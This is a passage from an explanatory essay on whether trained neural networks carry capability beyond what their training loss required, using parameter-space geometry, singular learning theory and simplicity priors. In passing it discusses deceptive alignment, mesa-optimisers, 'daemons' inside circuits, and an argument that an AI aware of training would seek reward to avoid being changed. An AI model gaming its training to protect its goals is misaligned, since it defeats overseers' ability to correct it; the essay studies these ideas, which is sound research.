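# How capable a trained neural network is likely to be, given its training score

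## The question, and the argument that a network is only as capable as its task required

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training procedure starts with random values and repeatedly makes small changes to them to improve the network's performance on some task, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. The training score measures how well the network did on that task under the conditions of training. It doesn't settle how capable the network is likely to be, and people who have thought about that question give very different answers.

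The question is difficult partly because "capable" can mean several things. *Task performance* is the score. *Capability* is what the network can do when someone uses it well, which includes doing the training task better than it did in training and doing tasks it wasn't trained on. The forum essay *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* gives the example of a model trained to predict the next move in every recorded chess game, by amateurs and grandmasters alike. The model scores well by predicting blunders as well as brilliant moves, so its ordinary play is middling. To get its best moves, a user may have to tell it to pretend to be Magnus Carlsen, a request that leaves its weights unchanged.

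*Surplus capability* is capability beyond what the training score required. Describing a network as having "more" or "less" of it is a simplification, since *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that general intelligence does not reduce to a single linear quantity.

### Equal scores, different computations

Suppose two networks are trained to add two numbers of up to four digits, using 992 of the 100,000,000 possible pairs, and both get all 992 right. (The figures come from a real experiment that Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope discuss in their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*.) One network stores the 992 answers in a table and gives zero for any other pair. The other adds column by column, carrying the one. If 4,217 + 3,985 was not in the training set, the second network still answers 8,202, while the first answers zero. Their training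 scores are identical, but the second network can also solve the remaining 99,999,008 problems, which its score did not require, and the first can solve almost none of them.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) found that several successful architectures were large enough to memorise their training data outright, so real networks can have room for the table. Belrose and Pope also describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded a classifier for failing on examples outside the training set. The networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where random guessing would score 50%. A network trained normally on the same problem scored 98.5% on new data.

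Two networks can also differ without either being more capable. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger imagines training a classifier on blue objects of one shape and red objects of another. A colour detector and a shape detector do equally well until someone swaps the colours. The usual name for this is underspecification, meaning that the training data do not single out one solution. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) conclude from this that standard testing cannot give assurances about how a widely deployed system will behave, because networks with the same performance may compute their outputs in essentially different ways.

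So a training score does not determine which computation a network performs, though it might make some computations far more likely than others. That is a claim about probability, and discussing it requires some vocabulary.

### The terms

A straight line is the simplest thing one can train. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* uses the line y = ax + b, where a and b are the parameters. Each pair of values, such as a = 2 and b = 5, is a point on a plane called the *parameter space*. A network with a billion weights has a parameter space with a billion dimensions, where each point is one setting of all the weights.

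*Loss* measures how badly a network is doing, and training adjusts the network to lower it. A common choice is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. With base-2 logarithms, a network that always assigns a probability of 1/2 to the right answer has a loss of 1, and one that always assigns 1/4 has a loss of 2.

*Gradient descent* is the usual way to lower the loss. Researchers at Uber describe ordinary training as choosing an initial point in parameter space and then slowly following gradients to a point with lower loss. If the loss rises at a rate of 0.2 per unit of some weight, and the step size is 0.1, the procedure lowers that weight by 0.02. It adjusts every other weight by the same rule at the same time. *Stochastic* gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the slopes from a random batch of perhaps 32 examples instead of the whole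 data set.

A *prior* over parameters is a probability distribution over weights before training, normally the one from which programmers draw the random starting values. A typical prior gives each weight its own bell curve centered on zero. If each curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 68% of the weights start between −0.1 and 0.1.

The *posterior* is the prior reweighted by how well each setting fits the data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give the standard formula. For a region U of parameter space, compute

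Z(U) = ∫ exp(−n·ℓ(w)) φ(w) dw, integrating over U,

where φ is the prior, ℓ the loss (in natural logarithms) and n the number of training examples. The posterior probability of U is Z(U) divided by Z for the whole space. If two regions have equal prior probability, and the networks in one have a loss lower by 0.05, then after 100 examples the odds in its favour are e⁵, or about 148 to 1.

A cruder posterior replaces the smooth reweighting with a threshold. It discards every network whose loss is above the threshold and keeps the rest in proportion to their prior probability. In principle, one can sample from it by *guess-and-check*, which means drawing weights at random from the prior and keeping the first draw that meets the threshold. If one draw in a thousand does, this takes a thousand draws on average. For any serious task it would take longer than the age of the universe, so guess-and-check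 is useful mainly as a standard of comparison.

The *volume* of a set of networks is the probability that a network drawn at random from the prior belongs to the set. If three in every thousand random draws pass a test, the passing networks have a volume of 0.003. *Bits of selection* measure the same rarity as the base-2 logarithm of one over the volume, so each additional bit halves the volume. A volume of 0.003 is about 8.4 bits, and picking the best of 1,024 random draws supplies 10 bits.

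Volume measures sets of weights, which is different from counting functions. The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of the weights to the input-output function the network computes, and many settings give the same function. (Swapping two internal units along with all their connections leaves the output unchanged, and ten such units in one layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways.) By Belrose and Pope's count, roughly 10^430,096,561 different functions give the right answer to all 992 addition problems, and nearly all of them are useless on the other pairs. Their number does not determine how much of the prior's probability falls on them. If random or trained weights tend to produce functions with short descriptions, the network has a *simplicity bias*, and the useful functions may be much more likely than a count would imply. The essay *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* illustrates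 "short description" with black-and-white images. A rule that outputs 0 when the number of black pixels is even fits in a line of code, whereas a rule that outputs 0 for an arbitrary selection of images needs a big lookup table.

### The argument

The argument that surplus capability is small has four premises.

1. Training picks a network roughly as a random draw, weighted by the prior, from among those that score well enough.
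2. Of the networks that score well enough, the more capable ones take up less volume.
3. Because parameter space has so many dimensions, the difference in volume is enormous.
4. Optimisation is too limited to overcome that difference.

Therefore a trained network probably has little capability beyond what its score required.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a random draw from the prior passes the threshold with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and that it both passes and is much more capable than it needed to be with probability 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰. By premise 1, the probability that training produces a much more capable network is the second number divided by the first, which is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. The thousand bits needed to pass the threshold cancel, so it doesn't matter how training found a network that passes. The extra hundred bits remain, and whether real networks have a gap of anything like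 that size depends on a volume calculation.

Premise 4 is needed even though premise 1 already describes the outcome of training, because "well enough" is not a fixed standard. Some kinds of extra capability would lower the training loss further, and a sufficiently powerful search would find them, ending up near the best network in the whole space, with a correspondingly extreme score. The argument therefore depends on training stalling well before that point. Other kinds of extra capability make no difference to the loss, such as the addition method's success on pairs outside the training set. More optimisation would not directly help to produce these, so for them the argument has to rely on premises 1 to 3.

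The conclusion is also relative to the task, so it does not predict that trained networks will be weak. Hubinger assumes in his talk that developers will eventually build training environments so complex that a network can do well only by understanding a great deal about the world. A network that did well in one would be very capable even if it had no more capability than the task required. The argument is reassuring about networks trained on simpler tasks. If it is sound, a network that has learned to sort mail or add numbers about as well as it had to is very unlikely to contain a general planner as well.

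Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) analyse the opposite possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that rank high on some objective, and they call a trained network of this kind a "mesa-optimizer". They worry that training could produce a powerful one even though the programmers never intended it. They illustrate this with evolution, which selected organisms for reproductive fitness and, in one lineage, produced animals that build computers. They offer this as an analogy and, to some extent, as proof that a selection process with a narrow criterion can produce abilities far outside it.

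### Who holds which part

The argument above combines parts from different sources, none of which states all four premises and draws the conclusion. Several of the people who supplied those parts had other aims.

Premise 1 is supported by the most direct measurement. The Oxford physicist Ard Louis (2020), with Chris Mingard and others, estimated how often SGD ends at a particular function and compared that with the probability of getting the same function by sampling weights at random and conditioning on the training data. The two correlated "remarkably well", although the second figure was estimated using Gaussian processes, a statistical approximation to wide networks, rather than by actually sampling weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, later built on the same Bayesian picture, in which the network's architecture determines the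 prior over functions. John Wentworth, in *How To Think About Overparameterized Models*, described approximations that such results need, including that the surface of perfect solutions curves about equally everywhere and that the density of starting points around a solution is roughly proportional to the density at the solution itself. Wentworth had not seen anyone check either directly.

Hubinger calls premise 1 "low path dependence" and contrasts it with high path dependence, where early accidents in a training run determine which network it produces, so a network's volume is a poor guide to how likely training is to produce it. Hubinger cites a case where researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT repeatedly on the same data and got copies that performed very differently on new tasks. In the talk, Hubinger leans "a little bit" towards low path dependence but treats both as possible.

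The nearest thing to a source for premise 2 is a passage by Beren Millidge, which Belrose and Pope quote. Millidge argues that full flexibility is inefficient, because a system that could serve any goal has to keep information irrelevant to its present one and forgo shortcuts that exploit the structure of the problem at hand. Millidge was writing about networks that separate a goal from the machinery for achieving it, so applying the argument to every kind of surplus capability stretches it somewhat. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* makes the broader claim that, for a fixed amount of computation, a general system will do worse than a specialised one at the things people care about. An older post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, raises the question of whether people overestimate the probability of general intelligences. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*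 applies the efficiency argument to search, which takes more computation than a shortcut would. It allows an exception for domains such as randomised mazes, which have no shortcuts.

The step from needing more bits to having a smaller volume, and with it premise 3, comes from Lucius Bushnaq in the dialogue *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* (Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives more weight to short ones). Among programs of a fixed length, a hypothesis that needs fewer bits leaves more bits free. Each free bit doubles the number of programs that implement the hypothesis, so saving 20 bits multiplies its volume by about a million. Bushnaq suggests that network weights behave something like programs in this respect, "maybe, sorta, kind of". If they do, a network's volume shrinks exponentially with the number of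 bits needed to specify its surplus machinery.

Premise 4 has two rather different kinds of support. The first is a calculation, in the discussion of Wentworth's post *Everyday lessons from high dimensional optimization*, showing that blind search scales badly. In n dimensions, a step in a random direction makes progress proportional to 1/√n, and changing one coordinate at a time gives only 1/n. With a million weights, those are a thousandth and a millionth. Gradient descent isn't blind, though, because it computes all the slopes at once. The second kind of support is closer to actual practice. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reports that standard optimisers reach solutions that fit far fewer training examples than the network has parameters, and attributes the shortfall to which solutions the training procedure can reach.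 Hubinger's talk suggests nearly the opposite as one possible explanation of low path dependence. Parameter space may have so many dimensions that training can reach essentially the whole set of minimal-loss networks. Anyone who holds both premise 1 and premise 4 has to explain how training can range widely enough to resemble a random draw and still be unable to reach much better networks.

The early work closest to this conclusion is Paul Christiano's 2018 post *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* A "daemon" here is an agent inside a program that solves the user's problem only because doing so serves its own ends. Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain one, and suspects not. If a daemon uses part of the circuit to decide whether to predict well, a smaller circuit could skip that step and just predict well. But the post doesn't settle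 the question, and it concerns the *smallest* solution, whereas the composite argument concerns the typical one. Christiano is also "pretty convinced" that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff induction, which favours short programs however long they take to run, so the intuition depends on which resource is scarce. *Limits to Learning* argues for a ceiling on different grounds, holding that the data available to a learner fundamentally limit its intelligence, whatever the learner is made of.

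*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* most bluntly denies that a network is only as capable as its task required. The post concerns reinforcement learning, where a network acts and training strengthens whatever earned reward. It argues that a smart enough system that knows it is in training will seek maximum reward whatever its goals are, because otherwise training would change it. On this argument, training then selects only for capability, so a search for the best-performing region of parameter space is a search for very capable agents.

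## Geometry: why most networks that pass a threshold barely pass it

Premise 3 of the argument is that more capable networks take up far less volume because parameter space has so many dimensions. The mathematics is easiest to see with balls. Shrinking a disc to 90% of its radius leaves 0.9², or 81%, of its area. Shrinking an ordinary ball the same way leaves 0.9³, or 73%, of its volume. In d dimensions, volume grows as the dth power of the radius, so shrinking the radius by a fraction δ leaves (1−δ)^d of the volume. When δ = 0.1 and d = 100, that is about 0.00003, so a point drawn at random from a 100-dimensional ball almost certainly lies in the outermost tenth of its radius.

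Networks behave the same way if the loss is shaped like a bowl, rising with the square of each weight's distance from its best value. The *excess loss*, ε, is the loss above the lowest achievable. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the networks with excess loss up to ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε. With d weights, they fill a d-dimensional ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Real bowls are steeper in some directions than in others, but the argument still holds. For example, changing the loss to 4w₁² + w₂² squashes the disc into an ellipse with half the area. This happens at every ε, so the factor of a half cancels when we divide one volume by another.

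Now set a pass mark at ε and draw a network at random from those that pass. The probability that it beats the mark by a fraction δ is

((1−δ)ε)^(d/2) / ε^(d/2) = (1−δ)^(d/2).

With δ = 0.01 and a thousand weights, this fraction is about 0.0066, so roughly one passing network in 150 has a loss at least 1% below the threshold. With a million weights, the fraction is about 10^−2182, and the average passing network has a loss only 0.0002% below the threshold.

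In bits of selection, halving the excess loss costs d/2 bits, which is 500,000 bits for a million weights.

This calculation assumes that the prior is roughly constant across the bowl and that every weight matters. The second assumption is badly wrong for neural networks.

### Directions that make no difference

The loss (u + v)² depends on two weights, but raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change it, so the networks with loss below ε form a strip instead of a disc. The strip's width is proportional to √ε and its length is fixed, so its area grows as ε^(1/2), the same rate as with one weight.

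Large networks have many such directions. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* gives a simple reason. If a network produces one number for each training example, then fixing its output on one example removes at most one dimension from the set of available weights. With N weights and k examples, at least N − k dimensions are usually left. A million-weight network trained on 1,000 examples therefore has at least 999,000 directions in which small movements don't change any of its training outputs. At most 1,000 directions affect the training loss, so the exponent is at most about 500, compared with 500,000 for the bowl.

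Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, provides the general version. A *singular* model is one where many settings of the weights give the same function, so the ordinary bowl approximation fails. For a smooth enough loss, the theory shows that the volume of networks with excess loss up to ε behaves, as ε becomes small, like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

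The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*. The multiplicity m affects only the slowly changing logarithm, and c is a constant. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) explains that λ equals d/2 for a regular model, where every weight matters, and is smaller for a singular one. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest case, where N_free of the N directions don't affect the loss and the loss rises quadratically along the others. Then λ = (N − N_free)/2. A direction where the loss rises only as the fourth power adds 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2.

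If we ignore the logarithm, the share of passing networks that beat the threshold by at least a fraction δ becomes (1−δ)^λ, which no longer includes the number of weights.

| λ | Share at least 1% below the mark | Share at least 10% below | Bits needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.005 | 50 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 2 × 10^−14 | 300 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 10^−23 | 500 |
| 500,000 | 10^−2182 | 10^−22,879 | 500,000 |

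With λ = 50, most passing networks are at least 1% better than they needed to be, so the claim that they barely pass hardly holds. Large improvements are still rare, because halving the excess loss takes 50 bits, or about 10^15 random draws. Premise 3 therefore has to rest on an estimate of λ, not on the number of weights.

### What the data do to the pass mark

Real training has no obvious threshold, but in the Bayesian picture the amount of data sets one. The number of networks at excess loss ε, weighted by the prior, is proportional to ε^(λ−1), the derivative of the volume. After n data points, the posterior multiplies this by about e^(−nε). The first factor grows with ε and the second shrinks, and their product is proportional to a gamma distribution with mean λ/n and standard deviation √λ/n.

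For example, when λ = 50 and n = 10,000, the typical posterior network has an excess loss of 0.005, give or take 0.0007. Doubling the data halves both numbers. The data therefore act as a soft threshold that tightens as n grows, and the typical network stays close to it. The relative spread is 1/√λ, which is 14% here and would be 0.14% for λ = 500,000.

This derivation treats the training loss as the loss on unlimited data. The loss on a finite sample fluctuates, and the mathematician Daniel Murfet gives a fuller formula in a comment on Joar Skalse's essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. In it, the expected loss on new data for a single posterior draw is L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν, the "singular fluctuation", measures how much the draws vary.

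The learning coefficient can also differ from one solution to another, so researchers use a *local* learning coefficient, computed from the volume around a single minimum. Among solutions with equal loss, the posterior puts most of its probability on those with the smallest λ. *Patterning* (2026) credits this principle to Watanabe and calls it internal model selection. If the losses differ, the posterior favors the solution with the lowest nL + λ log n, where L is the solution's loss. Suppose solution A has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 50, while B has no excess loss and λ = 100. With 10,000 data points, A scores about 561 and B 921, so the posterior is almost entirely on A. With 100,000 points, A scores 1,576 and B 1,151, so the posterior is almost entirely on B.

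This supports the argument that surplus capability is small. Machinery that improves the loss only slightly but substantially reduces the volume does not appear until there is enough data for the improvement to outweigh the reduction.

### How large is λ in a language model?

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large language model, but the λ/n result suggests a way to estimate it. Researchers can sample settings near the trained weights, with lower-loss settings more likely to be drawn, and measure how much higher the loss is on average than at the trained weights. Multiplying that average increase by the effective number of data points gives an estimate of λ.

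Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for Pythia, a family of open language models with copies released from many stages of training. For models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, the estimates were in the hundreds. If every weight of the largest model mattered, λ would be about 3.45 billion. With λ = 300, about one in 20 passing networks would beat the threshold by at least 1%.

I doubt that anyone should take these numbers literally, and Urdshals and colleagues list them under "unrealistic values". They used an effective data size of 30, so an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks' loss per token (a word or piece of a word) was about 3.3 higher than the trained model's. On a geometric average, the sampled networks gave the right token about 1/28 of the probability that the trained model gave it. Networks that much worse than the trained model have an average loss that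 reveals little about the volume of networks nearly as good as it.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found the same fault directly in Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size. When the samples were held close enough to preserve the model's predictions, they reflected only the prior and carried no information from the loss. The sampler also takes steps of finite size, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) concludes that this probably biases the estimate by an amount that depends on the step size.

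The estimates do seem to track how precisely a model's weights must be stored. Urdshals and colleagues also rounded each model's weights to a limited number of values and recorded how many values were needed to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over long stretches of training, that number rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). But both quantities rise steadily during training, so a close fit within one training run is weaker evidence than 0.98 suggests. It supports comparisons between stages of the same model much better than it supports the absolute size of any estimate.

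The exponent may not have a single value. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with one weight and a loss of c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. If c = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where the loss is 0.0002. The exponent is about 1/4 well above that loss, where the fourth power dominates, and about 1/2 well below it, where the square dominates. They therefore define a coefficient λ(ε) that depends on the scale of the loss.

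Ji and colleagues measured such a dependence in Pythia-1B. Within a region where the model's predictions barely changed, they computed how steeply the loss rose in different directions for each of the model's 144 components. The steepness varied continuously, with no gap between the directions that mattered and the rest. Increasing the resolution a hundredfold multiplied the number of directions that mattered by about 16. A lenient pass mark would therefore leave passing networks more spread out than a demanding one would. The thickness of the shell in a large language model remains uncertain by orders of magnitude.

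### From loss to capability

The argument so far concerns only loss. A conclusion about capability also depends on how quickly volume shrinks as capability rises. Suppose each additional unit of capability reduces the volume by b bits, which means multiplying it by 2^(−b). Then a passing network has at least k surplus units with probability 2^(−bk), and the average surplus is 1/(2^b − 1) units. That average is about a thousandth of a unit if b is 10, one unit if b is 1, and 144 units if b is 0.01. Exponential shrinkage alone therefore does not guarantee a small surplus, because b might be tiny.

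The shell calculation gives b only if a unit of capability corresponds to a fixed proportional fall in excess loss. If that fall is a halving, b = λ. But loss is an average over the training data, and an ability can matter a lot to a user while hardly affecting that average. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and learning arithmetic lowers the loss on those tokens by 3. The overall loss then falls by 0.003, which is 1% of an excess loss of 0.3. If λ = 50, that improvement requires about 0.7 bits.

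The volume may also not shrink at a constant rate as capability rises. The network that adds by carrying digits needs the whole method in place to get its first four-digit sum right, but almost nothing more to get the next million right. If the general method takes up more volume than the table it replaces, b is negative, and a typical network that passes the threshold does so by a wide margin.

A network can also exceed the threshold in many different ways, so showing that each extra ability is unlikely doesn't rule out extra capability. If one particular extra ability requires 30 bits, a passing network has it with a probability of about one in a billion. If a million different abilities each require 30 bits and seldom occur together, the probability of having at least one is about one in a thousand.

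Abilities that the loss does not measure at all are a separate case. Imagine a network with a million weights, of which 1,000 affect the training loss and 999,000 do not, and suppose the prior draws each weight independently. Requiring a low loss confines the first group to a thin shell. It does nothing to the second group, whose distribution among passing networks is exactly the prior. Whether those weights contain anything useful depends on what random weights tend to compute, and the closeness of the loss to the pass mark is no evidence either way. (In a real network the two groups share connections, so the separation is less clean.)

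Networks with equal loss may compute different functions, so Bushnaq and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary loss with a "behavioral loss", which measures how far a network's outputs depart from those of one particular trained network. This distinguishes networks that behave differently on the training data. It cannot distinguish a network that looks up sums in a table from one that adds by carrying, because the two give the same outputs on all the training data.

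Measurements on Pythia-1B suggest that λ is a poor gauge of ability, even when the loss does measure that ability. Ji and colleagues identified 26 components that the model uses to match brackets. They disabled each of these, and each of 118 other components, at successive stages of training and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Changes in this effect had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in the number of constrained directions for the other 118 components, but only 0.09 for the 26 that match brackets. Their explanation is that an established mechanism grows stronger along directions that the loss already constrains, so it can come to matter much more without changing the count. Urdshals and colleagues also caution that their framework covers how well a language model compresses text, but not yet what the model can do or any abilities it gains from later fine-tuning.

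### Does volume depend on how one writes down the weights?

One objection is that volume depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. For example, a weight can be recorded as w or as log w. The intervals from 1 to 1.1 and from 10 to 10.1 have the same length in w, but the first is about 9.6 times as long as the second in log w. If two solutions differ in this way in a thousand weights, switching to logarithms changes their relative volume by a factor of more than 10^980.

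Literal volume can even be infinite. In many networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged, and you can repeat this forever. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* notes that solution sets generally extend to infinity for such reasons, and suggests weighting volume by the network's initialisation distribution.

Measuring volume by the prior already does this, which answers most of the objection. Changing coordinates also changes the formula for the prior, so the probability of each set of networks stays the same. The exponent is even more robust. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites a proof that the local learning coefficient stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

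The remaining dependence is on the prior. It hardly matters in the limit of infinite data, provided the prior gives some density to every region, but it can be enormous with realistic amounts of data. Suppose the prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one solution needs a thousand weights to be near 0.5 that another solution can leave near zero. The density at 0.5 is e^(−12.5) of its peak, so the prior disfavours the first solution by a factor of e^12,500. Suppose also that the first solution has the same loss as the second but a λ lower by 50. After a million data points, its lower λ favours it by a factor of only about e^691, and it would take more than 10^108 data points to outweigh the prior.

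Unlike prior probability, training also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rescaling the weights changes the path gradient descent takes, so the prior alone does not determine which solution training will find.

### Does a small λ mean a simple function?

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes singular learning theory as a version of the slogan that learning prefers simpler solutions, where "simpler" means a smaller λ. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse objects that solutions with a smaller λ need not be simpler in any ordinary sense. Skalse's example is a learning machine with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree up to four, whose coefficients are products of its parameters. Skalse argues that it would favour a complicated polynomial over a plainer one that fits the same data, because more parameter settings produce the complicated one.

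Murfet was not sure that this example had the learning coefficients Skalse claimed, but agreed that someone could construct one that did. The coefficient measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct solution within a given model, and a model can make simple functions hard to refine. Skalse argues that what a network learns from limited data depends on its prior and its parameter-function map, and that singular learning theory abstracts away from both. Skalse expects low learning coefficients and simplicity to coincide in neural networks in practice, but attributes this to the map's bias towards simple functions.

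The two ended up close to agreement. Murfet thought that the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but not to explaining why neural networks in particular do. *My impression of singular learning theory* also plays down the theory's contribution, pointing out that the idea of a parameter-function map biased towards simple functions goes back to the 1990s and needs no algebraic geometry.

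Skalse's point seems right and important for the question of surplus capability. Showing that training favours a low λ would not show that it favours less capable networks. Whether it does depends on which abilities the architecture can implement easily, and that cannot be determined from λ.

### Are the singularities real?

Dmitry Vaintrob makes a different criticism in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*. A slight change to the loss usually destroys an exact singularity. For example, the loss w⁴ has exponent 1/4 at every scale, but adding c²w² for any positive c, however small, makes the exact exponent 1/2. Vaintrob argues that the exact λ therefore describes networks at a scale of loss that no real training run reaches.

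Vaintrob's main example is a network with 128 hidden units and 256 weights that learns to output zero. If all 128 outgoing weights are zero, the incoming weights have no effect, so λ is at most 64. The error also splits into successive components that shrink very quickly, and a component much smaller than 1/n has almost no effect on a posterior with n data points. Only a few components matter at realistic values of n, so the measured λ is far below 64. In a sampling experiment, it grew roughly as the square of log n. Vaintrob calculated that λ would reach its limit only with an astronomical amount of data.

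The calculation treated 64 as the exact value, but Watanabe has since pointed out that it is much lower, so less data is needed to reach the limit. Under Vaintrob's scaling, reaching a limit a quarter as high would take only the square root of the original amount of data. Vaintrob accepts the correction but maintains that the basic problem remains.

The shell calculation still works in a modified form despite this criticism, because it depends on how quickly volume shrinks near the chosen pass mark, not on an exact singularity. λ(ε) describes that rate, and Vaintrob regards measurements of this kind as well-grounded. In this example, as in Pythia-1B, the coefficient is lower at coarser scales, so using an exact value from the limit would make passing networks look more concentrated near the mark than they are.

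### Training does not stop at a pass mark

People usually train a network for a set number of steps or until progress slows, rather than stopping at a fixed loss. If the final loss is then taken as the threshold, "the network barely passed" is true by definition and predicts nothing. The shell result is informative only when someone sets the threshold independently of the outcome, for instance by stopping at the first network that reaches 95% accuracy.

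The Bayesian version avoids this difficulty by letting the amount of data set the standard, but it describes a posterior rather than a training run. Urdshals and colleagues note that the theory of how solutions replace one another is mature for Bayesian learning, while the corresponding observations for SGD remain empirical. The experiments in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* give a reason for caution about applying the Bayesian result to training. In networks with about 20 weights and four data points, the number of free directions did not seem to predict well which solution training would find. Those networks are too small to show whether the same is true of large ones.

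Low-loss regions become harder to reach as the target loss falls. *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* reports experiments that restricted training to a random subspace of the weights. The chance of reaching a given loss jumped from nearly zero to nearly one once the subspace had enough dimensions, and a lower target loss required more dimensions.

But a tiny region can still be easy to reach for a procedure that uses the gradient. If the loss surface is a perfectly round bowl in a million weights, the gradient points straight away from the centre, and a single modest step against it can bring every weight 1% closer to its best value. That step moves the network into a ball with 0.99^1,000,000 of the original volume. This is equivalent to about 14,500 bits of selection, so a blind search would need around 2^14,500 draws to do as well. The loss surfaces of real networks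 are far less convenient, but the example shows why rarity under the prior does not, by itself, make a better network hard to find.

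## Priors: which functions random weights tend to compute

How rare a capable network is depends on which functions random weights tend to compute. The parameter-function map turns the prior over weights into a prior over functions. For a function f,

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_w = f] φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior over weights and f_w is the function that the weights w compute. The bracket equals 1 when that function is f and 0 otherwise, so P(f) is simply the share of random draws that compute f. Whether gradient descent follows this prior is a separate question.

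### A case small enough to count

Suppose a single unit has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two weights, w₁ and w₂, both drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero and 0 otherwise. Its truth table lists its outputs for the four possible inputs, so there are 16 possible truth tables.

A quarter of the time both weights are negative, and the unit always outputs 0. Another quarter of the time both are positive, and it computes OR, which is 1 unless both inputs are 0. If w₁ is positive and w₂ negative, the output for two 1s depends on which weight has the larger absolute value. Half of these draws compute "x₁" and half compute "x₁ and not x₂", so each function has a probability of 1/8. Swapping the signs gives "x₂" and "x₂ and not x₁", also with a probability of 1/8 each. So only six of the 16 possible truth tables occur, and these don't include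 AND or XOR, which is 1 when the inputs differ.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019). For a unit with n inputs, the number of 1s in the truth table is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. With seven inputs, the table has 128 rows, so the probability of drawing all zeros is 1/128. If all 2¹²⁸ truth tables were equally likely, it would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The many tables with exactly 64 ones that the unit can compute have a combined probability of 1/128, so each is, on average, much less likely than the all-zeros table.

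They also proved that, in very wide networks, adding layers of ReLU units makes lopsided tables even more likely. (A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.) With enough layers, the two constant functions have nearly all the probability. The preference for lopsided tables also depends on how the inputs are coded. If "off" is −1 instead of 0, a single unit gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, so every table has exactly 64 ones and the preference disappears. It returns as layers are added.

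Lopsidedness is a crude measure of simplicity, though. The table 010101… is half ones, and anyone can describe it in a few words.

### The simplicity bound

A better measure is the *Kolmogorov complexity* K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints f's truth table. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, took a bound from algorithmic information theory, the study of shortest descriptions, and applied it to neural networks:

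P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b), approximately.

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1 and b = 0, the probability is at most about one in a million for a function that takes 20 bits to describe, and about one in 10³⁰ for one that takes 100 bits.

The bound holds because likely outcomes are easy to name. Suppose random weights compute f once in 1,024 draws. At most 1,024 functions can be that likely. A program that contains a description of the network can work out the probability of every function and list them in order, and it then needs only about 10 more bits to pick out f. So K(f) is at most about 10 plus the length of the network's description. In general,

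K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c,

and rearranging this gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+c). A function that really takes 500 bits to describe can't be common, because if it were, the network itself would supply a shorter description.

No program can compute K(f) in general, so researchers approximate it with a compression method, which is one reason for the adjustable constants. They usually use Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the new patterns a compressor finds as it reads the truth table from start to finish.

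Valle Pérez and colleagues list several conditions for their argument. The network's description must be short compared with those of the functions, there must be many functions, and many weight settings must give the same function. The map from weights to functions must also be nonlinear and must not produce mostly pseudorandom outputs, which a compressor would wrongly score as complex. The argument treats weights as discrete, which they are on a computer.

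Even when all of this holds, the bound doesn't prove that a network has any bias, because it would still be true if every truth table were equally likely. Experiments have to show that the bias exists.

### Experiments on seven binary inputs

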